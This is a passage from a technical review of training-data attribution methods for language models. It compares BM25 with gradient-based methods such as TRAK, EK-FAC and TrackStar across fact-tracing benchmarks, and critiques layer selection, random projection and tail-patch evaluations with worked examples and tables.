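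BM25 trails LESS on Pythia-1B, at 0.305 against 0.500, because the query about Ferrero and the example about cheese share hardly any informative word except "Canada", which true facts about Canada also contain. A true statement that somebody's life ended in Canada would match the query better than the cheese example does, but the benchmark would count retrieving it as an error.

The answer word still helps BM25 somewhat. On Pythia-1B, BM25 has a mean reciprocal rank of 0.771 and LESS has 0.772, so both find a first correct example about equally early. A method also doesn't need gradients to beat BM25. On Llama-3.1-8B, comparing internal states works as well as gradient cosine.

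The Pythia-1B figures also rest on very few queries. Jiao and colleagues kept only the test questions to which the model gave the false answer in all five runs. Pythia-1B gave false answers about 9% of the time on roughly 275 test questions, which leaves no more than about 25 queries. The difference between 0.500 and 0.493 therefore means nothing. (A perfect score is out of reach too. Each swap affects about 62 training examples on average, and only 50 of them fit in the top 50.)

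The new labels also differ from FTRACE's in what they mark. FTRACE's labels mark sentences that state the queried fact, but no training example states that Ferrero died in Canada. The new labels instead mark examples that taught the model to replace one country with another. BM25's score drops because of both the reduced word overlap and this change in target, and these results don't show how much each contributes.

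### Articles with the answers taken out

Li and colleagues keep factual support as the goal but make the distractors harder. Their benchmark, FakeWiki, starts from 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles that three language models wrote. The team removed near-duplicates and any title that a language model judged to refer to something real. Each article has five questions, with answers of at most five words.

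Each article also has "retro-generated" versions, which put the five answers inside an article on an unrelated topic. These count as correct, as the paraphrases do. Anti-documents never count as correct, because the instructions for writing one are to edit the article lightly until it doesn't correctly answer any of the five questions. For example, if an article says an invented bridge opened in 1887, its anti-document might omit the year or give 1892.

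Li and colleagues trained nine public models of 1.1 to 8 billion parameters on the text, then asked them each question plainly and in four reworded forms that make its wording a less reliable clue. The query is the model's reply, usually together with the question. The table shows the percentage of queries with at least one correct document in the top ten, averaged over the nine models.

| Method | Plain questions | Reworded questions | All questions |
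|---|---|---|---|
| Best text search | 55.7 | 32.7 | 37.3 |
| STEERFUSE | 69.2 | 35.5 | 42.3 |
| Supervised ranker | 77.2 | 46.0 | 52.2 |

The top row favors text search, because it takes the best of eleven searches separately for each model and form of question. STEERFUSE combines a text search with a signal that compares the model's internal state as it reads a document to the output vectors for the words of the reply. The combination scored only 2.0 points higher on average than the better of the two alone, and Li and colleagues attribute about 96% of the benefit to the text search. STEERFUSE's lead is therefore weak evidence that it can trace what the model learned.

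The supervised ranker is a small network that learns to give a reply and its supporting documents similar vectors. Li and colleagues trained it on four-fifths of the articles and tested it on the rest, so it can't have memorised which documents were right. It beat the best text search in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and question form. On plain questions, its strongest version used only text embeddings, not the model's internal states. The internal states helped most on one kind of reworded question, where their Recall@10 was more than three times that of the text embeddings. That is better evidence that the model contributes, but its states could still help because they represent meaning well rather than because they record where a fact came from.

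The ranker may also have learned to mark down anti-documents whatever the question, because every anti-document in its training data was a wrong answer and cutting facts out of an article may leave recognisable gaps. An experimenter could check this by scoring each article and its anti-document against an unrelated question. If the original still scored higher, the ranker would be detecting the edits.

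Li and colleagues didn't test BM25 or any gradient method. Of their eleven text searches, only MinHash is based on shared words. It estimates the proportion of short word sequences that two texts share, and it never scored above 0.5%. MinHash is a poor substitute for BM25 because a five-word answer has little overlap with a 500-word article, even when the article contains it. BM25 would give a lot of weight to one rare name that appears in both the question and the article, so it might have done far better.

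Recall@10 also makes the anti-documents a weaker test. A method that can't tell an article from its altered copy will tend to rank both highly, and it passes if the original is in the top ten. A more direct score would be the share of queries on which the original outranks its own anti-document, which would be 50% for guessing.

### Did the models also learn from the anti-documents?

Li and colleagues imply, but do not state, that the nine models were trained on the anti-documents. They describe the training text as the articles and their variants, and they list anti-documents among the variants. They also define the candidate set, which includes the anti-documents, as text that the models had been trained on.

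If the models did train on the anti-documents, these are wrong answers only in the sense that they don't support the right fact. A model still learned about the topic from them and, where the edit changed a fact, learned a competing answer. If the model replies that the bridge opened in 1892, the anti-document is the more likely cause, yet the benchmark marks it wrong and the original document right. Li and colleagues don't describe a step that removes incorrect replies. Adding one would remove the clearest mislabelled cases.

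Correct replies are less of a problem, but their labels still mark the documents that support a reply, not necessarily those that influenced it. An anti-document that repeats an invented name many times could help a model recall what it read about that name elsewhere. Li and colleagues warn against treating a high rank as a definitive causal claim.

If the models did not train on the anti-documents, the labels would be sounder, but the test would partly measure whether a method can tell training text from other text, which is a different task from choosing among training examples.

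### Invented functions and their distractors

These benchmarks differ in their models, training text, queries and labels, so it is hard to say why BM25 wins on one and loses on another. Yu and colleagues make this criticism of earlier fact-tracing tests, and in their own benchmark, CATT (Controlled Attribution Benchmark), they try to change one property at a time.

In the main task, Yu and colleagues teach invented functions to Qwen3.5-4B, a public model with 4 billion parameters. They add new function names and answers to its vocabulary. For instance, f7 returns v7 for every whole number. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the training documents in seven styles, including a tutorial, a test file and a cheat sheet. A query looks like "The output of f7(42) is", with v7 as the answer. The documents never use the phrase "the output of", and their examples never use the numbers from 1 to 100 that appear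 in queries.

In one version of the task, each document has a matching one-line distractor, such as "The output of g7(42) is v7". The distractor copies the query's phrasing and ends in the same answer, but is about a different function.

The test has 50 facts with *N* documents each. The score is Recall@*N*, the share of a fact's *N* documents that a method ranks in its top *N*. A random ranking would score 0.02 without distractors and 0.01 with them. Like EK-FAC, TRAK approximates the influence function. It first compresses each gradient to 4,000 numbers, or to 126,976 in the second row of the table.

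| | *N* = 1 | *N* = 5 | *N* = 10 | *N* = 30 | *N* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| TRAK, less compressed | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRAK, with distractors | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| EK-FAC, with distractors | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
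| BM25, with distractors | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Training passes over each document | 200 | 40 | 20 | 7 | 4 |

As the number of documents per fact rises from 1 to 50, TRAK's score falls from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC's falls from 0.70 to 0.45. Distractors reduce both scores to nearly zero in most settings. BM25 finds every document without distractors and at least 89% with them.

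Much of TRAK's collapse comes from compression, a setting that the user can change. At *N* = 50, the standard version finds 7% of the documents, while the version with the larger representation still finds half. Repeated facts therefore explain only part of the poor result in the first row.

The last row of the table is a reason for caution about the rest. Yu and colleagues kept the number of training steps roughly constant, so the model trains on each document fewer times as the number of documents grows. The number of candidates also rises, from 50 to 2,500. The experiment therefore doesn't show that repetition causes the whole decline. A lower score also may not always be a mistake. When fifty documents contain the same fact, each one's individual effect is close to zero, as with near-duplicates, and small errors in the estimate can easily push it down the ranking.

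The fine-tuned models also lost much of their general knowledge, so their gradients may be rather different from those of an ordinary chat model. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3.5-4B scored 49.5% on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. After learning each function from ten documents, it scored 31.5%, or 19.7% when the training data included distractors.

### How averaging hides the evidence

Yu and colleagues explain the failures by what they call dilution. Only a few tokens in a document state the fact, but the document's loss is an average over all its tokens. Writing *ℓ<sub>t</sub>* for the loss at token *t*, the gradient dot product between a query *q* and a document *d* is an average too:

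$$\nabla L(q)\cdot\nabla L(d)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla L(q)\cdot\nabla \ell_t$$

Each term on the right is one token's score. Suppose a source has 240 tokens, ten of which score 6 each, and the other scores sum to zero. Its average is 60/240 = 0.25. A distractor of 12 tokens, in which four score 2 each and the rest score zero, averages 8/12, or about 0.67. The distractor ranks higher even though its best tokens score only a third as much as the source's best tokens.

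The usual loss makes this worse through the factor of 1 − *p* described earlier, which shrinks the gradients of well-predicted tokens. To see where that factor comes from, start with the numbers *z<sub>i</sub>* that the model computes for each token *i* in its vocabulary. The model turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Let *y* be the token that actually comes next and *p* its probability. The usual loss, also called cross-entropy, is

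$$-\log p=-z_y+\log\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Its derivative is −(1 − *p*) with respect to *z<sub>y</sub>*, and *p<sub>i</sub>* with respect to any other *z<sub>i</sub>*. The negative log-odds leaves the correct token out of the sum:

$$-\log\frac{p}{1-p}=-z_y+\log\sum_{j\neq y} e^{z_j}$$

The derivatives are now −1 and *p<sub>i</sub>*/(1 − *p*). Multiplying both by 1 − *p* gives the derivatives of the usual loss. The parameters affect either loss only through the numbers *z*, so by the chain rule the same factor of 1 − *p* applies to the whole gradient.

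For a vocabulary of three tokens with probabilities 0.99, 0.006 and 0.004, where the first is correct, the derivatives are (−0.01, 0.006, 0.004) for the usual loss and (−1, 0.6, 0.4) for the negative log-odds. The two vectors point the same way, but the second is 100 times longer. Its length stays between 1 and √2 however close *p* gets to 1.

Fine-tuning teaches the model to predict the tokens that state the fact. Once a document has named f7, the model gives v7 a high probability, so v7 adds almost nothing to the document's gradient. An unusual phrase that the model gave a probability of 0.3 keeps 70% of its weight, although it is unrelated to what f7 returns.

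### The repair and its limits

Yu and colleagues' repair combines the negative log-odds with averaging only a document's ten highest-scoring tokens. The table separates the effects of the two changes on Recall@*N* for the gradient dot product, with distractors and 50 documents per fact:

| | All tokens | Ten highest-scoring tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Usual loss | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Negative log-odds | 0.35 | 1.00 |

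The two changes separate the sources from everything else only when combined. The repaired EK-FAC also has nearly perfect recall on the function tasks. TrackStar, which divides out the length of the whole document's gradient, improves only from an average of 0.03 to 0.13 with distractors.

The distractors are hard partly because they have only about 12 tokens, while the documents have around 250, so averaging the token scores favours the distractors, as in the example above. When Yu and colleagues used the negative log-odds and summed the token scores instead of averaging them, the gradient dot product's mean recall with distractors rose from 0.05 to 0.85. Distractors as long as the documents would show more clearly how much the shared phrasing misleads gradient methods.

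TRAK has an additional problem because it multiplies each document's score by 1 minus the average probability of its tokens. The model has nearly memorised the source documents, so their factor is below 0.01, while the distractors' factor is between 0.17 and 0.20. This gives a distractor's score about 20 to 30 times as much weight as a source's. Dropping the factor raised the average for the less compressed version of TRAK from 0.00 to 0.40.

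The repair works less well on CATT's other task, which teaches rules for sorting objects. For example, a suitcase goes to the "Birch" queue if it has a red strap and to the "Cedar" queue otherwise. The queries use a different noun, such as "valise", and a new combination of properties. In one case, the negative log-odds moved a source from 1,499th out of 1,500 to 12th by giving more weight to the words for the queues and less to the names of objects. But the average recall of EK-FAC, the best gradient method, rose only from 0.19 to 0.55. BM25 scored 1.00 because each rule has its own property words and the queries repeat them.

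The repaired scores may not be better estimates of influence. The model was trained on the usual loss, and another training step on a token it already predicts with near certainty would hardly change the model, as the small gradient correctly indicates. The negative log-odds can recover a trace of earlier learning.

The repaired scores could also reflect a subtler kind of word matching. With the new loss, a document's ten highest-scoring tokens contain the answer 3 to 11 times as often as the document as a whole. Matching the answer alone can't explain the results, because the distractors end in the same answer. Matching the answer together with the function's name could. A run on Qwen3.5-4B from before fine-tuning, with the new names already in its vocabulary, would show how much of the success needs training. (The new loss also helped when Yu and colleagues judged rankings on FTRACE by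 retraining, which points to more than matching words.)

### Names that appear nowhere else

Each kind of distractor removes some explanations for a success and leaves others:

| Distractor | Shares with the query | What can't explain success against it | What still can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated text | almost nothing | ranking the same texts first for every query | any shared word or topic |
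| True fact with the same answer | the answer | matching the answer alone | other features of the altered examples |
| Query's phrasing with another name | phrasing and answer | matching phrasing or the answer | matching the name |
| Anti-document | name, topic and some wording | matching the name or topic | matching the answer, or noticing the edits |

The entries in the third column hold only if the score requires the source to outrank the distractor. Recall@10 does not.

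CATT's distractors leave the name as a clue, which explains most of BM25's success. Take the version with ten documents per fact, where there are 1,000 texts including the distractors. A common formula for the weight of a word that appears in *n* of *M* texts is

$$\ln\frac{M-n+0.5}{n+0.5}$$

The name f7 appears only in its own ten documents, so its weight is about 4.5. The word "output" appears in all 500 distractors, so its weight is zero or negative, and the software replaces that with a small value. BM25 therefore gives little weight to the phrasing that the distractors copy from the query. A handful of distractors might have caused more retrieval errors than 500 did.

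Invented facts make a benchmark's labels reliable because the model must have learned the answer from the experiment's own documents. But these facts usually come with invented names, which are the rarest words in the collection and make the right document easy to find by word overlap. Real names have a similar effect when they are rare enough. For example, band members' names let BM25 find rewritten passages among 320,000 texts.

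Akyürek and colleagues tried to avoid this in a synthetic version of FTRACE with 5,000 made-up entities. Each entity has four names; the fourth entity, for example, is called "entity-4", "4-entity", "entity-IV" or "IV-entity". They also reworded the relations between entities. Attribution methods were much more competitive with BM25 on these data, especially when the wording varied. However, the model has to learn which names refer to the same entity, and a method may fail because the model hasn't learned this.

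Another solution would be to keep one name and add texts that use it without stating the fact. In CATT, these could be documents about who wrote f7 or when a programmer should call it, but not what it returns. BM25 could then distinguish the sources from these texts only by the answer, and only if the query includes it. Adding CATT's one-line distractors would make the answer alone unreliable too, so a method would have to connect the name with the answer. CATT has results for BM25 and gradient methods, but none of its distractors keep the name. FakeWiki includes such distractors but has no results for BM25 or any gradient method.

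## Choosing parts of the gradient by their retrieval score

The benchmarks with invented facts compare attribution methods with each other. Hinterleitner and colleagues built theirs for a more practical purpose, to learn how to shrink a gradient of 1.2 billion numbers. Each gradient takes up 4.7 GB, which is too much to store for every training example. An experimenter can keep the gradient of a few weight matrices and discard the rest, or compress the whole gradient into a shorter vector. These two options are the "select" and "project" in the paper's title.

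### An earlier dispute over layers

To save computation, researchers used to compare gradients in the last layer only. Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, argued that this was a poor choice because the examples' gradients there largely cancel out. They measured this with a ratio for each set of weights *W*:

$$C(W)=\frac{\text{total length of the steps that single examples call for}}{\text{distance that } W \text{ actually moves}}$$

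If 51 examples push a weight up by 1 and 49 push it down by 1, the weight moves by 2 and the ratio is 100/2 = 50. Each of these examples gets a large influence score from a weight that hardly changed.

In a small network that sorts news articles by topic, the ratio was 1,863 for the first layer, which holds the word embeddings, and 2,966 for the last. Yeh and colleagues then deleted the examples that ranked highest for a test article, retrained the network, and measured how far its score for the right topic fell. The average fall was 0.077 when they ranked examples by the first layer, 0.065 by all layers and 0.016 by the last. So part of the gradient could do at least as well as the whole. They limited their claim about the last layer to classifiers and noted that it may not hold for models that generate text.

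Vitel and Chhabra (2025) tested larger models in *First is Not Really Better Than Last* and disagreed. They added noise to the training data of eight language-understanding tasks, removed the 30% of examples with the lowest influence scores, and retrained. The cancellation ratio was at best weakly related to the resulting accuracy. On Mistral 7B, early and middle attention layers worked best, and the best layers beat the worst by 10–15%. On the smaller RoBERTa-Large, a group of late attention layers worked best for one attribution method, and the embedding worked best for another. On Llama-3.2 1B, no choice of layers beat removing examples at random.

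The best part of the gradient therefore seems to depend on the model and the method, which is a good reason to search for it again for each combination. Both teams judged layers by retraining, so they could try only a few options. Hinterleitner and colleagues judge them by retrieval accuracy, which takes so little compute that they can try thousands.

### Greedy selection

The model's 113 weight matrices have 2<sup>113</sup> subsets, or about 10<sup>34</sup>, so nobody can test them all. Greedy selection builds up one subset a step at a time:

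1. Compute the retrieval accuracy of each matrix alone and keep the best one.
2. Try adding each of the other 112 matrices to it, and keep whichever gives the highest accuracy.
3. Repeat until all 113 are in, then look for the point where accuracy was highest.

This takes 113 + 112 + … + 1 = 6,441 accuracy calculations. It can miss a pair of matrices that work well together if neither does well alone. Many matrices fail on only a few paraphrased queries, so there must also be many ties. The algorithm in Hinterleitner's thesis keeps the first tied matrix it reaches, so exactly which matrices it selects may not mean much.

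The search needs only the stored dot products for each matrix. Write *q<sub>k</sub>* and *c<sub>k</sub>* for the parts of the query's and the candidate's gradients that belong to matrix *k*. For any subset *S* of the matrices,

$$\cos_S(q,c)=\frac{\sum_{k\in S} q_k\cdot c_k}{\sqrt{\sum_{k\in S} q_k\cdot q_k}\;\sqrt{\sum_{k\in S} c_k\cdot c_k}}$$

Every term is a single number. For 988 queries with five candidates each, there are 4,940 × 113 = 558,220 products between a query and a candidate, plus at most 223,288 products of a gradient with itself. These numbers, fewer than 800,000 in total, replace about 9.3 TB of gradients without approximation.

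In an invented example with one source, one distractor and two matrices, each gradient has a squared length of 1 in matrix A and 9 in matrix B.

| | Matrix A | Matrix B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query · source | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Query · distractor | 0.2 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Product of the two lengths | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Cosine with source | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.17 |
| Cosine with distractor | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.29 |

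With matrix A alone, the source ranks first. With both matrices, the distractor ranks first, because B's gradients are longer and B gives the distractor a higher score. Greedy selection would pick A, and adding B would then lower accuracy. The program must store dot products rather than cosines, because adding the cosines would give 0.9 for the source and 0.5 for the distractor, the reverse of the full gradient's order.

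### Random projection

Random projection makes no choice between matrices. It multiplies the gradient *g*, which has *M* entries, by a matrix *R* with *d* rows whose entries are +1 or −1 at random:

$$p(g)=\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\,R\,g$$

Each of the *d* new numbers is thus a sum of all the gradient's entries with random signs. To see why this preserves dot products, take one row *r* and two gradients *g* and *h*:

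$$(r\cdot g)(r\cdot h)=\sum_i r_i^2\,g_i h_i+\sum_{i\neq j} r_i r_j\,g_i h_j$$

Since *r<sub>i</sub>*² is always 1, the first sum is exactly *g·h*. The second has mean zero because the signs are independent. Averaging over *d* rows reduces the typical error in the cosine to at most about 1/√*d*.

Hinterleitner and colleagues tested projections to 1% and 5% of the gradient's length (about 11.8 million and 58.8 million numbers). Even at the smaller size, *R* for the whole gradient would take up more than 50 petabytes, so they projected each weight matrix's gradient separately and joined the results. In the 1% version, an attention matrix's gradient is reduced to about 42,000 numbers, which gives an error of about 0.005 in that matrix's cosine. The error is smaller for the larger matrices.

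### Accuracy and cost

| | Paraphrased queries | Model-generated queries |
|---|---|---|
| Full gradient | 0.993 | 0.218 |
| Random projection, 1% and 5% | about 0.994 | near 0.2 |
| Best greedy selection | 0.998 | about 0.36 |

On paraphrased queries, the best selection uses less than 5% of the parameters. On model-generated queries, accuracy also peaks early as matrices are added. Adding more matrices after the peak lowers accuracy to that of the full gradient. The selected matrices come mostly from the MLP and from attention's query and output projections. As expected from the mathematics, random projection gives accuracy close to the full gradient's, whether that is high or low.

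The paper also reports a large difference in computing time, measured on H100 chips for the paraphrased queries:

| Computation | Hours | Estimate with caching |
|---|---|---|
| Dot products for all 113 matrices | about 4 | |
| Greedy search | 0.03 | |
| Projection to 1% | 158 | 53 |
| Projection to 5% | 765 | 255 |

The main comparison is 4 hours against more than 900, but the 900 hours cover two projections, and a user would need only one. They also include repeated work, because the program projected a gradient again each time it appeared in a comparison. This took 5,928 projections, 988 for queries and 4,940 for candidates. Storing each result would require only 2 × 988 = 1,976, a third as many, which matches the paper's estimate of about 300 hours. Hinterleitner and colleagues say they lacked the storage for this. At the 1% size, the projected gradients would take up about 93 GB.

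The size of the projection matters even more. Going from 1% to 5% made the computation take nearly five times as long, so projecting to much shorter vectors should be much faster. By the 1/√*d* rule, projecting the whole gradient to 10,000 numbers would give a typical error of about 0.01. Whether that is accurate enough depends on how far the source's cosine usually is from the best distractor's, but it is odd to judge the speed of projection only at sizes above 11 million.

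Gradients can also be projected faster. The gradient of a weight matrix is a sum of products of two much shorter vectors, one from the layer's input and one from the error signal at its output. A program can compress these vectors before multiplying them, so it never has to build the full gradient. *What Is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe et al., 2025) uses this approach and reports up to 6,500 times the throughput of more compute-intensive methods on an 8-billion-parameter model, with competitive accuracy. *GraSS* takes advantage of the many near-zero entries in gradients and reports a further throughput gain of up to 165% over earlier methods on billion-parameter models.

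The 4-hour selection run identifies which matrices to keep, but its stored dot products cover only the 4,940 pairs in the benchmark. A new query needs new gradients for itself and its candidates, unless someone has stored the selected parts, whereas a stored projection works for any later query. Selection also needs a set of queries with known sources, and the 4 hours don't include the time to write them. Selection probably still takes less compute than the projections in the paper, but the factor of more than 200 is weak evidence about projection in general.

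### Choosing and scoring on the same queries

A more serious problem is that greedy selection chooses matrices at every step by their accuracy on all 988 queries, and the reported accuracy is on the same queries. Neither the paper nor the thesis describes a held-out set. Some of the reported improvement may therefore come from matrices that happened to suit these queries.

The effect is largest where scores are close to chance. With five candidates, the luckiest of 113 independent guessers would score about 0.23, and the luckiest of 6,441 about 0.25. The 6,441 subsets that greedy selection tries overlap heavily, so their scores aren't independent, which reduces the inflation. But each step also builds on subsets that scored well by luck in earlier steps, which increases it.

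Luck can't explain the whole result on model-generated queries. The best single matrix already scores about 0.33, roughly ten standard errors above chance, and picking the best of 113 adds only two or three standard errors. But luck might explain the rise from 0.33 to 0.36 when a second matrix is added, which is about 30 queries. Suppose the second matrix changes the outcome on 200 queries, each equally likely to go from failure to success or from success to failure. The net change has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of √200, or about 14 queries. If the 112 possible additions were independent, the best would gain about 35 queries without being any better on new ones.

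The score of 0.998 on paraphrased queries has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its advantage over the full gradient is five queries out of 988, and the search had thousands of chances to find a subset that succeeds on those five. The comparison with projection is also unfair, because nobody tuned the projections to the queries.

An experimenter could fix this in minutes by splitting the queries into five groups, selecting matrices on four of them, scoring the result on the fifth, and repeating this until each group has been scored. The dot products are already available, and one greedy search takes about two minutes. If the experiment uses both paraphrased and model-generated queries, the two made from the same source should go in the same group. The experimenter could also select matrices on paraphrased queries from some sources and score them on model-generated queries from others.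 Given what Vitel and Chhabra found, a subset that passes these checks would still need testing on a second model before anyone recommended it more widely.

### Matching the full gradient or finding the source

Even if the selected subset keeps its advantage on new queries, it may not give better explanations, because the advantage comes from leaving out parts of the full gradient.

Hinterleitner and colleagues measured this departure too. They listed a representation's cosines for all 4,940 pairs of a query and a candidate, did the same for the full gradient, and computed the cosine between the two lists. On paraphrased queries, the 1% projection reached about 0.999. On model-generated queries, a subset of matrices needed about 55% of the parameters to match the projections, even when the greedy search aimed at this similarity instead of accuracy. (A value of 0.999 sounds closer to perfect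 than it is. The lists can still differ by about 4.5% of their overall length, enough to reverse some close rankings.)

One view is that the projection is the better explanation, because a training step changes all the matrices and the full dot product estimates how much the step lowers the query's loss. In the example with two matrices, a step on the distractor lowers the loss by 2.9 times the step size, and a step on the source lowers it by 1.7 times. Using matrix A alone picks out the source, which the benchmark counts as correct, but ignores most of the step's effect. If the full gradient is the right estimate of influence, the subset's extra successes are errors about influence that happen to agree with the label. The paper calls the discarded matrices noisy for the retrieval task, but a matrix can be useless for finding the source and still account for a large part of the training effect.

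The argument for selection is that the full gradient is also an imperfect standard. Sindlinger and colleagues note that comparing gradients directly ignores the curvature of the loss, which can change the ranking. If the loss curves ten times as sharply in matrix B as in A, the influence function divides B's contribution by ten. The source's score becomes 0.8 + 0.09 = 0.89 and the distractor's becomes 0.2 + 0.27 = 0.47, so the source is now more influential, which agrees with the ranking from matrix A alone. Dropping a matrix is a crude form of this reweighting that sets the matrix's weight to zero.

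Greedy selection uses only the labels and no information about curvature, which weakens this defence. It would drop matrix B whether the curvature there was high or low. The defence needs evidence that the selected matrices rank examples more like a good influence estimate does, and nobody has shown this.

Projection has a similar gap, because its guarantee covers dot products between gradients, while the influence function also needs the inverse of the Hessian or of a matrix that approximates it. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* that preserving distances between gradients is not enough to preserve influence scores. Without further adjustment, the projection must have at least as many dimensions as the rank of the matrix being inverted, which in a large network is typically close to the number of training examples. A projection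 to a few thousand dimensions can't meet this condition for millions of examples.

In practice, methods often add a constant λ to the matrix's eigenvalues λ<sub>j</sub> before inverting it. The necessary size then grows with what Hu and colleagues call the effective dimension:

$$d_\lambda=\sum_j\frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda_j+\lambda}$$

With eigenvalues of 100, 10, 1 and 0.1 and λ = 1, the rank is 4 but the effective dimension is about 2.5. A larger λ allows a smaller projection, but it also changes the score that the projection approximates. A similarity of 0.999 to the full gradient's cosines therefore doesn't show how well the same projection would preserve influence-function scores.

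For paraphrased queries, the choice between the two views hardly matters, since projection and selection differ by about four successes in 988. For model-generated queries, the best selection finds at least 130 more sources than the full gradient. But the source may have had little effect on the model's answer to these queries, so finding it is weak evidence that the selected subset attributes answers better. The thesis recommends selection for retrieving sources and projection for preserving the full gradient's similarities. Its results support this recommendation better than the paper's broader claim that selection gives more accurate attributions.

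## Retrieval success, influence and usefulness

Whether part of a gradient can explain outputs better than the whole gradient depends on what counts as a good explanation. An explanation can be faithful to the model, plausible to a reader, or useful for a task, such as correcting a model or settling a copyright claim.

An explanation can be plausible without being faithful or useful. For the model's own answer about brain cells, the LIMA example with almost the same question is a very plausible explanation. It is faithful only if training on that example affected the answer, and useful to a developer only if, say, editing the example would stop the model from writing that brain cells move short distances. Retrieving the example does not show that either condition holds. Experimenters can test faithfulness by changing the training and measuring what happens to the output.

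### Finding a fact and raising its probability

Chang and colleagues ran a retrieval test and an intervention on the same 5,415 facts. Their main model has 8 billion parameters and was trained on C4, a large collection of web text. Each query combines a prompt, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:", with the right answer, "USA". Each method ranked 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences for each query and, in a second experiment, all 365 million passages of C4.

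The retrieval score is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), and the intervention is called a tail-patch. Starting from the finished model, the experimenters take one more training step on a single retrieved text, with the same settings as in pretraining, and measure the change in the probability of the right answer. Write *u* for the prompt, *y* for the answer, θ for the finished model's parameters and θ<sub>i</sub> for the parameters after a step on the text ranked *i*-th. The score for a query is then

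$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\big[p_{\theta_i}(y\mid u)-p_{\theta}(y\mid u)\big]$$

and the reported figure is the average over all queries.

| Method | MRR, Wikipedia | Tail-patch, Wikipedia | MRR, C4 | Tail-patch, C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | +0.41% | 0.687 | +0.83% |
| Embedding similarity | 0.620 | +0.31% | 0.636 | +0.54% |
| Gradient cosine | 0.300 | +0.71% | 0.252 | +1.95% |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | +0.90% | 0.338 | +2.11% |
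| Sentences labelled as stating the fact | | +0.52% | | |

(The gradient cosine here first divides each entry of the gradient by its typical size. TrackStar also gives less weight to whatever the prompts have in common.)

The text searches find more facts, but the texts found by the gradient methods have a larger effect. The last row matters most for retrieval tests. A perfect retriever would return exactly the labelled sentences in that row, yet a training step on them raises the probability of the right answer less than a step on the texts TrackStar retrieves.

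Some of TrackStar's choices look wrong to a reader. For a prompt stating that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, its top passage is the biography of a California professor whose first name is also Alemayehu. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model may be inferring the place from the name, in which case the passage is a faithful explanation even though it seems implausible. Other choices are probably errors, such as the top passage for Cadillac's founding in Detroit, which advertises a podcast about comics and Happy Gilmore.

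The gap between the two measures may be narrower in stronger models. TrackStar's MRR rose with model size and amount of training, so the texts it ranked as most influential were more often ones that state the fact.

The tail-patch test gives gradient methods an advantage over BM25, though, because they predict the effect of a small training step, which is close to what the test measures. The test also works equally well on text that the model has never seen. The model was trained on C4, but the Wikipedia sentences were a separate collection, so a high score for a Wikipedia sentence can't mean that the model learned the fact from that sentence.

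The queries also use the right answer even when the model would have given a different one, as it would have for 1,592 of the 5,415 facts. For those queries, the score shows which texts would correct the model rather than which ones explain its output.

The experiment does help answer an earlier question, whether dividing by gradient length improves estimates of influence or only makes explanations more specific. On C4, the gradient dot product had a tail-patch score of +0.04%, compared with +1.95% for the cosine. Chang and colleagues find this somewhat surprising, because a text with a very long gradient should have a large effect on almost any answer. They conclude that dividing by length removes noise. Their optimizer, Adafactor, may be another reason. It rescales each step, so a text with a long gradient doesn't necessarily move the model far.

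### Generated sentences reverse the order

*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* applies a similar check to sentences written by a model, and BM25 beats TrackStar there. The paper, by Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, introduces a method called DABGO. It trains one copy of the model to make the generated text more likely and another to make it less likely, with ten steps each, then ranks the training passages by how much their loss differs between the two copies. This assumes that if training on the output changes how the model predicts a passage, training on the passage also changed how the model predicts the output.

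The experimenters score each method by the relative change in the probability of the generated text *x* after one training step on its top *k* passages together:

$$\tau_k=\frac{|p_\theta(x)-p_{\theta_k}(x)|}{p_\theta(x)}$$

They trained two small GPT-2-style models from scratch, one on Wikipedia abstracts and one on books from Project Gutenberg. The table gives the average change in percent.

| Method | Wikipedia, *k* = 1 | Wikipedia, *k* = 10 | Gutenberg, *k* = 1 | Gutenberg, *k* = 10 |
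|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 1.6 | 8.8 | 42.9 | 50.0 |
| BM25 | 159.1 | 57.0 | 75.7 | 103.0 |
| TrackStar | 3.9 | 8.9 | 61.7 | 56.2 |
| Embedding similarity | 43.5 | 29.9 | 127.5 | 215.8 |
| DABGO | 133.8 | 77.7 | 98.3 | 355.1 |

TrackStar had the largest effect in the experiments by Chang and colleagues, but here it is hardly better than random passages. The reversal has no single clear cause because the two set-ups differ in many ways. The models here are far smaller, the queries are whole sentences instead of short answers, and TrackStar runs without its correction for what the queries share. Berdoz and colleagues attribute BM25's success at *k* = 1 to generated sentences that overlap heavily with the training text. If a model has nearly copied a passage, a training step on that passage should make the generated sentence much more likely.

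The absolute value makes these scores hard to interpret. A passage that makes the sentence less likely counts as much as one that makes it more likely, but a reader who asks where a sentence came from presumably wants the second kind. A fall in probability also can't exceed 100%, while a rise has no limit.

The percentages make the changes look larger than they are, because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. In a text of 100 tokens, raising each token's log-probability by 0.007 about doubles the text's probability, since it multiplies it by *e*<sup>0.7</sup>. This probably explains why even random passages change the probability of the Gutenberg texts by 40 to 50%.

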